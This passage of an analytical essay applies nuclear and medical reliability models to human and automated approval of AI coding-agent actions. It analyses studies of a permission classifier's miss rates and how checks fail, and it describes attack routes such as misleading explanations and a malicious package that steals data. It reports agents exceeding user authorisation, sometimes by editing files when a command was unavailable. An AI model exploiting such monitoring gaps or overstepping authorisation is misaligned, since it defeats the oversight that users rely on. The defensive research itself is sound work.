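The other approach separates alpha factors by type of equipment. Starting estimates for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% below the general ones, and those for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times the general ones. Ma and colleagues report agreement that analysts should prefer these values to the general ones and treat the values for separate causes as more uncertain. If a general figure is this inaccurate for different machines in the same plants, it would be rash to apply one to people.

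In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, from the same conference, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) criticised the separation by cause. The database allows only one cause per failure, though most failures have several. In one example, humidity from a steam leak stopped a pump after reaching the controls through a cabinet that maintenance staff hadn't sealed. Coders have also given the same event different causes in different records. For about a quarter of the entries in the dataset, the uncertainty is so wide that Wishart and colleagues consider the value undetermined.

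More data would help, but American plants now produce less of it. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at these plants in 1997–2001, about 33 a year, and 13 in 2017–2020, about 3 a year. Chatri and Stiller report in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that countries have pooled their records since 1994 because these failures are so rare.

When one digital control system can disable several pieces of equipment, Ma and colleagues recommend modelling the dependence explicitly, as the NRC's older guides do for other shared equipment.

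According to Wishart and colleagues, when storms, debris or other extreme conditions cause a failure in a group of two components, both fail about 22% of the time, roughly ten times the average. The same conditions can also cause the emergency in which the plant needs the equipment, so they want analysts to model these failures as consequences of that emergency rather than as random events.

Attacks on an approval step can work the same way, because an attacker who sends a harmful request may also control the explanation that every reviewer reads. Suppose β between two reviewers is 0.1 for ordinary mistakes but 0.5 for these attacks. Even if each reviewer's miss rate stays at 0.1, their joint miss rate rises from about 0.018 to about 0.053. A company that estimated β from ordinary mistakes would expect the second reviewer to stop far more attacks than that reviewer does.

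## How much does a second human reviewer help?

If two reviewers each miss one bad request in ten, the rate at which both miss the same request could range from 0.01, if their misses are independent, to 0.1, if they always miss the same ones. Nuclear analysts usually estimate this rate with the dependence model in THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The model's numbers come from judgment, and studies of real double-checking are too weak to show which of them fits an approval step.

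### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe five levels of dependence between two human actions: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. At zero dependence, the second person is just as likely to err whether or not the first person did. At complete dependence, the second person always fails when the first one does. The three levels in between are weighted averages of these extremes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine all five into one formula, which for two reviewers becomes

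Pr(second misses, given that the first missed) = a + (1 − a)k.

Here k is the second reviewer's own miss rate, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that stands for the degree of dependence. The table uses a miss rate of 0.1 for both reviewers. The last column gives the beta factor that would produce the same joint miss rate.

| Level | Weight a | Second reviewer's miss rate when the first has missed | At k = 0.1 | Joint miss rate | Equivalent β |
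| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.16 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.53 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The beta factors (β) are close to the weights (a) because the two models are nearly the same for a pair of reviewers. If each reviewer has a miss rate of Q, THERP gives a joint miss rate of aQ + (1 − a)Q², and the beta-factor model gives βQ + (1 − β)²Q². The difference shrinks as Q falls. A company that has already chosen a THERP level for two reviewers therefore shouldn't add a beta factor for the same dependence.

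The weights also limit how much a second reviewer can help, however good that reviewer is. Suppose a specialist working alone would miss one bad request in a thousand. At low dependence, the specialist still misses about 5% of what the first reviewer missed, so the joint miss rate falls by a factor of about 20 instead of 1,000. At moderate dependence the limit is a factor of 7, and at high dependence it is 2.

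If each reviewer misses 40% of bad requests and dependence is high, together they miss 28%. Removing all the dependence would lower that to 16%, but halving each reviewer's miss rate would lower it to 12% even with dependence still high. Samanta and Mitra (1981) used their own model of reactor maintenance in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* and similarly found that, in many cases, making each action more reliable and changing the type of system was better than trying to reduce the dependence.

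The right level of dependence may also differ between safety functions. Suppose a second employee reviews the customer-file request. Both employees know the customers well, and each misses 10% of wrong files. If dependence is low, about 1.5% get past both. But if neither has read the contract, they may miss the same half of all unlawful transfers. Dependence is then complete, and the second employee adds nothing to the legal check.

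### Where the levels came from

The handbook's model replaced the one in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. For moderate dependence, the study used the square-root estimate described earlier. For high dependence, it used the square root of the product of the values for moderate and complete dependence. It had no level for low dependence.

Swain and Guttmann wrote that their new model would give somewhat higher failure estimates, which is true at the low error rates they expected of reactor operators. For two actions that each fail once in a thousand times, the estimate at moderate dependence rises from about 0.00003 to 0.00014. But when the individual error rate is above 1 in 36, or about 0.028, the old formula gives the higher estimate. With miss rates of 0.1, it gives 0.032 and the new one gives 0.023. For reviewers as unreliable as those in the approval experiments, the old formula is therefore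 more cautious at moderate dependence.

Swain and Guttmann "make no apology" for relying on their own judgment for many of the handbook's numbers and models, and hope that others will verify them. They tell analysts to use real data on dependence wherever it exists, and to choose the higher level when in doubt between two. Analysts should also assign higher dependence when two actions are close together in space or time, or serve related functions.

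Most of the chapter concerns successive tasks by one person, but it also discusses one person checking another's work. Swain and Guttmann thought zero dependence would be "most unusual" in that situation, and complete dependence less unusual but still unlikely. That leaves the three middle levels, and at a miss rate of 0.1 the joint miss rate still varies almost fourfold across them.

Yang and Park report that the weights had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. They tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the 14.3% that THERP assigns to moderate dependence. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials, and a student failed both actions in only one or two of them.

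The estimates also depend heavily on the basic error rate, which Yang and Park assumed to be 0.001 because they thought the rates in the experiment already included some dependence. In one pair, students who failed the first action failed the second about 53% of the time, which gives a weight of 53%. But students failed that second action in about a third of all trials, and using that as the basic rate would lower the weight to about 30%. The experiment tested one person's successive actions, so we can infer little about two reviewers from either figure.

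### How later methods assign a level

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, keeps THERP's five levels but gives analysts a table for choosing among them. The choice depends on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time and in the same place, and whether new cues appear before the second one. Analysts assign complete dependence when the same crew acts in the same place at nearly the same time, and low dependence when different crews act far apart in time.

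If two people on one team approve a request on the same screen a minute apart, and the analyst treats the team as a crew, SPAR-H would give the second approval no credit. That would be about right if the second person approves because the first one did, but it may be too harsh if they read the request separately.

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) also warns against treating a decision as a simple movement. SPAR-H's basic error rate of 0.001 for an action is meant for things like pressing a button or turning a dial. "Diagnosis" in SPAR-H covers all the thinking involved, even deciding to act, and analysts should normally include it. An analyst who gave clicking "approve" an error rate of 0.001 because it is a button press would leave out the judgment that the company wants from the reviewer.

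The NRC's newer family of methods, IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), models how the first failure changes the situation for the next person. Under the NRC's dependency guide, the analyst first identifies how two failures are related and whether they are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For the cases in between, the analyst can make a quick screening estimate or a more detailed one that includes any change in conditions caused by the first failure. For example, if the first reviewer takes most of an hour to approve a request that must go out by noon, the second reviewer has less time and is more likely to miss a problem. The analyst would then recalculate the second reviewer's error probability under those conditions.

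Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, attributes dependence between two actions to conditions that affect both, such as stress or a poor display, and questions the idea that one error causes the next. A misleading summary can make both reviewers approve an attack even if neither knows what the other decided. But if the second reviewer can see that a trusted colleague has already approved the request, the first reviewer's error can also contribute directly to the second's.

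### Why regulators set floors

Multiplying several small error probabilities can give a result too low to believe. Four independent reviewers who each miss 5% of attacks would together miss about six attacks in a million. The calculation leaves out unusual deceptions that would fool all four, and these could easily be more common than that.

Nuclear analysts therefore use floors, minimum values for the joint probability of several human errors in one accident sequence. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* introduced the practice. SPAR-H uses a floor of 0.00001, based partly on the rate of cardiac death, since an operator could collapse at the controls. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, found no consensus on how to set floors and proposed its own, from 0.0001 to 0.000001 depending on the circumstances. The evidence for any particular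 value is still weak.

These floors would rarely change an estimate for an approval step, because two reviewers with miss rates of 0.1 have a joint miss rate at least a thousand times higher than the SPAR-H minimum. A company that wanted to use a floor would need a much higher one, based on how often one deceptive request fools all its reviewers.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide a closer comparison than control rooms. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is a reduction of 29%, or slightly less than one error per 1,000 medicines. The researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

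If the errors found in single-checked medicines are typical of those one nurse misses, a second nurse misses about 71% of them. For nurses who miss 10% of errors alone, that would put dependence between high and complete. But two independent nurses could produce the same result if each misses 71% of these particular errors. Some errors may be impossible for a checker to detect, such as a wrong dose that matches a wrong prescription. To tell dependence from poor detection, researchers would also need to know how many of these errors the second nurse would catch alone.

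*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar benefit, a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions still had omitted doses. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review either didn't define independent double-checking or didn't investigate whether nurses were doing it, so the review can't rule out that a properly independent second check helps.

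In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's result. In a "primed" check, the second nurse knows the result and confirms it. For example, a nurse who has calculated a dose of 5 ml may ask a colleague, "This is 5 ml, isn't it?", and the colleague may read the label and agree without repeating the calculation. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that routine checks range from independent to primed, so two signatures don't prove that the second check was independent. Common obstacles to double-checking include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

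An approval screen can prime the second reviewer in the same way. If the customer-file request reappears with "Approved by Maria" under the agent's explanation, the second reviewer knows what answer is expected and who would be embarrassed by a refusal. Hiding Maria's decision until the second reviewer has answered would remove that influence. But both reviewers would still read the agent's explanation, so a false statement in it could mislead them both.

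Comparing hospitals with different policies doesn't settle the matter either. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian neonatal units and compared their odds of reporting at least five errors a year. The odds were six times as high in units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation as in units that double-checked every drug. They were only 1.65 times as high in units with no double-check, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how willing staff were to report mistakes.

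### Two payments at Citigroup

In August 2020, three people approved a payment that cost Citibank about $900 million, much of which it couldn't immediately recover. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank had been asked to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of its client, the cosmetics company Revlon. It also paid off the loans themselves, which weren't due for another three years.

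The federal trial court in New York explained in its findings how this happened. To make the interest payment, staff had to enter it in the bank's loan software, Flexcube, as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. This meant changing three fields. The contractor who entered the payment changed only the field labelled "principal". A second contractor checked the entry and a Citibank manager gave the final approval, and all three believed that this one field was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount, and some money, the interest, was supposed to leave.

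The second and third approvals offered almost no protection, because the approvers looked at the same settings with the same mistaken belief. In reliability engineering terms, the root cause was misunderstanding the screen, and the coupling factor was that everyone in the approval chain shared that misunderstanding. A fourth approver with the same belief would probably have approved the payment too.

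THERP handles a case like this badly because it assumes each person's error depends only on the one immediately before. Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that this simplification isn't entirely valid. With miss rates of 0.1 and high dependence, THERP puts the chance that three people all miss at 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.03, so the third person seems to help almost as much as the second did. The beta-factor model, with the equivalent β of 0.53, gives about 0.053, so the third person adds almost nothing. The beta-factor result fits the Revlon payment better, since the same mistaken belief caused the whole group to miss the error. SPAR-H partly corrects for the problem by requiring at least moderate dependence for a third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for a fourth.

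The trial court let the lenders keep about $500 million that they had refused to return. An appeals court overturned the decision in 2022, and Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

Citigroup made a much larger mistake in April 2024, but caught it. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (Irish Times, 2025, republished from the *Financial Times*) describes how four small payments to a customer's account in Brazil got stuck after a sanctions check. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't. A second person assigned to check the transaction also missed the error.

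A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank had posted the payment. The bank reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank. This employee was looking at the payment's effect on the bank's accounts, whereas the third approver of the Revlon payment had looked at the same settings as the first two. The different source of information probably mattered more than having a third person.

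The size of the mistake must also have helped. A credit of $81 trillion would distort almost any balance, while an extra $28,000 might have gone unnoticed. The third employee was also not the last protection. Citigroup said that a payment of this size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*).

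Neither case gives a miss rate for second reviewers, because payments that reviewers stop don't make the news. The Irish Times reports that Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the funds. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no full public record. Outsiders also can't tell how many wrong payments Citigroup's checkers caught before processing.

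### When each reviewer relies on the other

Adding a second reviewer can also make both reviewers less careful. If Maria knows that a colleague will check the customer file after her, she may skim the request, and her colleague may skim it because Maria has already approved it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The study of oncology nurses lists it among the objections to double-checking, along with the extra work and the need for full attention.

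The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument of this kind about safety systems in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Guards may shirk if they assume others will act, and managers may take greater risks because they feel better protected. Each new guard might also be an insider who helps a thief.

The point about insiders applies less to approvals, because an extra guard gains access to the site, while an extra reviewer whose agreement is required can't approve anything alone. The points about shirking and risk-taking still apply. For example, a company might let its agent send larger files because two people now approve each transfer.

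Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, are more optimistic about overlapping checks. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed flight operations on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. Many people watched each landing, and even the most junior were expected to stop operations if they saw something wrong. But carrier crews train together constantly and see the results of their mistakes immediately, whereas a reviewer who fits file-transfer approvals around other work may never learn that an approved transfer was an attack.

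In a 1993 review of 78 studies, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found that people generally try less hard in groups than alone, but that this difference shrinks or disappears when others can evaluate each person's contribution. A company could therefore record each reviewer's decision and reasons separately, though this may also encourage reviewers to make decisions that protect them from blame.

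THERP's formula can show how much shirking would cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 10% of bad requests, and both reviewers become less careful when they work as a pair. If their misses are independent, the pair still does better than the single reviewer until each one misses about 32% of bad requests. The limit falls to about 27% at moderate dependence and 17% at high dependence. So at high dependence, if each reviewer in the pair missed 20%, the company would have been safer with one reviewer working alone.

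## Do automated checks miss the same cases as people?

Automated checks often miss the same cases as people, though the best evidence comes from one company's test of its own product. In that test, an automated check caught 96% of the dangerous commands that people caught, and hundreds more that people missed. People caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, so using both would have been barely safer than using the check alone. Software engineers worked out one reason for such overlaps in the 1980s. Some cases are hard for everyone, so even independent checkers tend to miss the same ones.

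### Some cases are harder than others

Suppose a company buys two programs that inspect requests for attacks. They come from different developers, share no code, and neither receives the other's results. Each misses 10% of attacks, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the true rate is probably higher. Write θ for the difficulty of a case, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen checker of this kind misses it. Two checkers chosen separately both miss that case with probability θ². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all cases, which by the definition of variance gives

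joint miss rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product of the miss rates. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, and otherwise it raises the joint miss rate.

For example, suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are subtle, and two programs each miss 5% of the crude ones and 55% of the subtle ones, independently within each type. Each program's average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1. The rate at which both miss the same attack is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325, more than three times the 0.01 expected if their failures were independent overall. Subtle attacks account for 93% of these joint misses. On THERP's scale this is between moderate and high dependence, even though the programs have nothing in common except the attacks they inspect.

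Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to checkers of one kind, which find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended it to checkers that work by different methods, A and B, so that each case has two difficulties:

joint miss rate = (average θ_A × average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer attacks than independent checkers would. Suppose half of all attacks are in long requests and half in short ones. An employee misses 18% of attacks in long requests and 2% in short ones, while a program that needs more context misses 2% in long requests and 18% in short ones. Each misses 10% overall, but their joint miss rate is 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0036, about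 a third of the rate for independent checkers.

Improving two checkers can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes programs more reliable but may also make them less diverse. A company might face the same problem if it used one set of seeded tests both to train its employees and to adjust its automated check. Both would miss fewer attacks, but the attacks they still missed might overlap more.

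### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers once hoped to avoid software failures by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

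Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct answers more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times, calculated from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. In two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Of two programs with this fault, one failed 231 times because of it and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

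Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, and one of the most experienced programmers made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They used one small problem and warned that the result might not extend to others. They did not conclude that separate versions are useless. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that using several versions makes a system more reliable than using one, but no agreement on how much.

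Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making it easy to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

People also tend to be wrong about the same items. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) analysed three large sets of human judgments: labels for small photographs, guesses at the emotion an actor was portraying, and forecasts of world events. Three people were all wrong about a photograph 39 times as often as they would be if they were equally accurate but their errors were independent. For the emotions and the forecasts, the ratio was 2.7.

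### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

None of this settles whether people and programs find the same cases hard. Anthropic's August 2026 study of its coding agent is the most direct evidence, because it compared decisions by people and by an automated check on the same dangerous commands. The check is a language-model classifier that replaces most permission prompts in "auto mode", allowing actions it classifies as safe and blocking the rest.

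A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. These counts are enough to rebuild the full table, which Anthropic did not publish:

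| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The percentages below are calculated from this table. Testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same command 9.5% of the time (0.864 × 0.110). They actually both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%.

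The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates, 11.0%, which left little room for a difference larger than the observed one percentage point. The observed rate is about 60% of the way from the rate expected under independence to that limit. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the misses had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the commands that the classifier allowed, instead of 6.

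The benefit of a second control therefore depends heavily on which one the company already has. Adding the classifier to a company that relied on people like these testers would reduce its misses from 910 to 110, while adding the people to a company that already used the classifier would reduce its misses only from 116 to 110. In the second case, employees would catch about one more of every 175 dangerous commands, but they would also have to review all the harmless ones.

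In THERP's formula, the dependence weight that reproduces the joint miss rate is about 0.62 if the classifier checks first, which is between high and complete dependence, but only 0.01 if the person checks first. The second weight is so low because the testers missed so many commands that the classifier's miss rate on those was almost the same as its overall miss rate.

### How far to trust the table

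The most important cell in the table has only six commands. If each tester's decision were a separate trial, a 95% interval for the share of the classifier's misses that people caught would run from about 2% to 11%, still below the 15% they caught among the commands the classifier blocked.

But the decisions may not be independent. Anthropic does not state how many different commands the vendor used. If there were about ten and the classifier always missed the same one, most of its 116 misses would be repeats of a single case. The six refusals would then show only how noticeable that command was, and a different set of ten could give a different result. Showing a hundred commands to ten people each would give a much better estimate of overlap than showing ten commands to a hundred people each.

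The setting was also artificial because, as in the other approval experiments, the testers had nothing of their own to lose. People might trust an agent more after months of using it on their own projects.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published while making auto mode the default. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed on his blog that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks.

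Habitual clicking may have made the testers' misses look more independent of the classifier's than they would have been if the testers had paid attention. A person who approves without reading misses easy and hard commands alike, so those misses have no particular connection to the classifier's. If, for illustration, testers read only a fifth of the prompts, and whether they read one didn't depend on the command, then to produce the results in the table they must have caught about 73% of the commands that they read and the classifier blocked, and 26% of those that they read and it allowed. A company whose employees read every request this well would have a joint miss rate of about 8.2%, more than twice the 3.5% predicted by multiplying the two separate miss rates. Careful reading would still reduce the joint miss rate, but by much less than it would if the misses were independent.

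A person and an AI system may both miss a hazard because it is unusual or because the evidence is hidden. This is a problem for a common argument for combining people with AI. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision, so its errors are largely unrelated to lapses of human attention. In one of his examples, a person misses 20% of laboratory hazards and an AI system misses 30%, and he multiplies the two to get a joint miss rate of 6%. The argument is reasonable for misses caused by fatigue. Without assuming independence, though, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Radpour does recognise that people may defer to wrong answers from an AI system, and he calls such correlated errors the most dangerous case.

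### Miss rates in other tests

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

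This supports the claim that auto mode is safer than ordinary manual approval, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. The percentages describe flagged sessions, so they would change if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. No session had both kinds of approval, so the comparison can't show whether automated checks and people miss the same cases.

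The classifier's miss rate varies widely with the test cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, which used 128 requests written so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. While working on these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the system let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

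| Test | Cases | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real actions that went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 253 actions, some of them authorised | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, so not all of the variation comes from the cases. But the range is so wide that quoting a single miss rate would be misleading. Ji and colleagues say their 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from different workloads and don't contradict each other. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the variance of difficulty is large.

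Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier didn't check. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can normally review and undo those edits. About 37% of the actions in the test were such edits. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often got the same result by editing a file. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

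A person might have caught some of the edits the classifier never checked. With manual approval, the agent normally asks before it modifies a file, so the person has a chance to refuse. Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so we don't know how many of these edits people would have stopped.

### Rules that nobody gave the checker

Many of the misses in such tests may come from missing information more than from poor judgment. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the same 128 requests on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The products' automated checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation.

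One user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and reran the checks on the same actions. The "before" figures come from repeated decisions, so they differ slightly from the original figures.

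| Product | Unauthorised actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model helped much less. Codex's check missed 77 of 84 unauthorised actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The check therefore also blocked far more acceptable actions.

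The added rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A company would have to write its own rules and would probably forget some. The requests were also deliberately ambiguous, and none of the unauthorised actions came from an attack. The study is therefore better evidence about what causes misses than about how often they occur in ordinary work.

A missing rule is a coupling factor. Three models from three companies will all approve the deletion of a colleague's files if none of them has been given the rule against it. A human reviewer with no more information would probably approve it too. But the user who wrote the request may know whose files they meant, and might refuse immediately. The person and the program would then miss different cases, because the person has information that the program lacks.

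For the customer file, a program that wasn't given the contract would add no more to the legal check than a second employee who hasn't read it. But a program given the relevant clause might catch transfers that the employee would still miss.

A checker can lack facts about the target as well as rules. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker can't tell whose job it is without seeing the results of the agent's earlier searches. Yang and colleagues tested a set of models that had been given the rules in writing. The models still missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they saw only the commands, but 4% when they also saw the search results. The volunteers who judged approval screens for Hossain and colleagues also missed fewer bad requests when they could see more of what the agent had done.

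Anthropic deliberately withholds some of this information from its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the text of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions planted by an attacker never reach it directly. The employee in the customer-file example relies on the agent's explanation, so a false one could deceive the employee without affecting the classifier. However, the classifier might miss a wrong recipient that is obvious only from an earlier search.

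Some attacks would look ordinary to both automated checks and people. Willison describes a third-party software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running its tests. The download tool is malicious and steals the user's data. The command looks like routine preparation, so a person would have no obvious reason to refuse it, and Willison was not sure how any version of auto mode could stop it.

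Even when the classifier has the information it needs, it can overestimate what a user has agreed to, as people also do. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from an earlier version of the classifier, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An employee who remembers that a manager asked for "the customer mailing" might make the same mistake and approve a transfer that the manager never had in mind.

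### When the person sees the program's answer

Anthropic's testers were answering ordinary permission prompts. A company that combines human reviewers with an automated check may well show the reviewers the check's verdict, which can create dependence between the two that wasn't there before.

Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi studied this in breast-cancer screening, where a program marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a human reader makes the decision. They treated the reader and the program as one system. The chance that the system misses a cancer is

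Pr(program marks it) × Pr(reader misses it, given a mark) + Pr(no mark) × Pr(reader misses it, given no mark).

Improving the program leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but it may also lead readers to trust the absence of a mark. For example, if a program marks 90% of cancers, and readers miss 5% of the marked ones and 50% of the others, the program and readers together miss 9.5%. If a better program marks 95% but readers now miss 90% of the unmarked cancers, together they miss 9.25%, only slightly fewer, even though the program's own misses have halved. These numbers are invented, but the group's later experiments found that readers who used the program missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers who worked without it.

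The effect also depended on the reader's skill. When the group reanalysed data from a trial of such a program, they found that it slightly helped the less skilled readers with the easier cancers, but the most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. An average over all readers and cases would have hidden both effects.

Mammogram readers are specialists who expect to find some cancers, so the size of the effect may be different for approval steps. But an approval screen showing "automated check: no problems found" gives the employee a similar reason to stop looking. Hiding the verdict until the employee has answered would prevent this, as it would with a second reviewer.

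Auto mode avoids this by not asking the person in most cases. Actions that the classifier approves go ahead, and manual prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because the person doesn't check what the classifier misses, auto mode's miss rate on the planted commands would be the classifier's 11.0%, not the joint rate of 10.4%.

Sharing information seems to matter more than sharing a method. Beaumaster and Schrater found that forecasters who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. But three forecasters on one team, who could see each other's forecasts, were all wrong about 1.2 times as often as three from different teams. The forecasters may not have joined teams at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

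### Using several models

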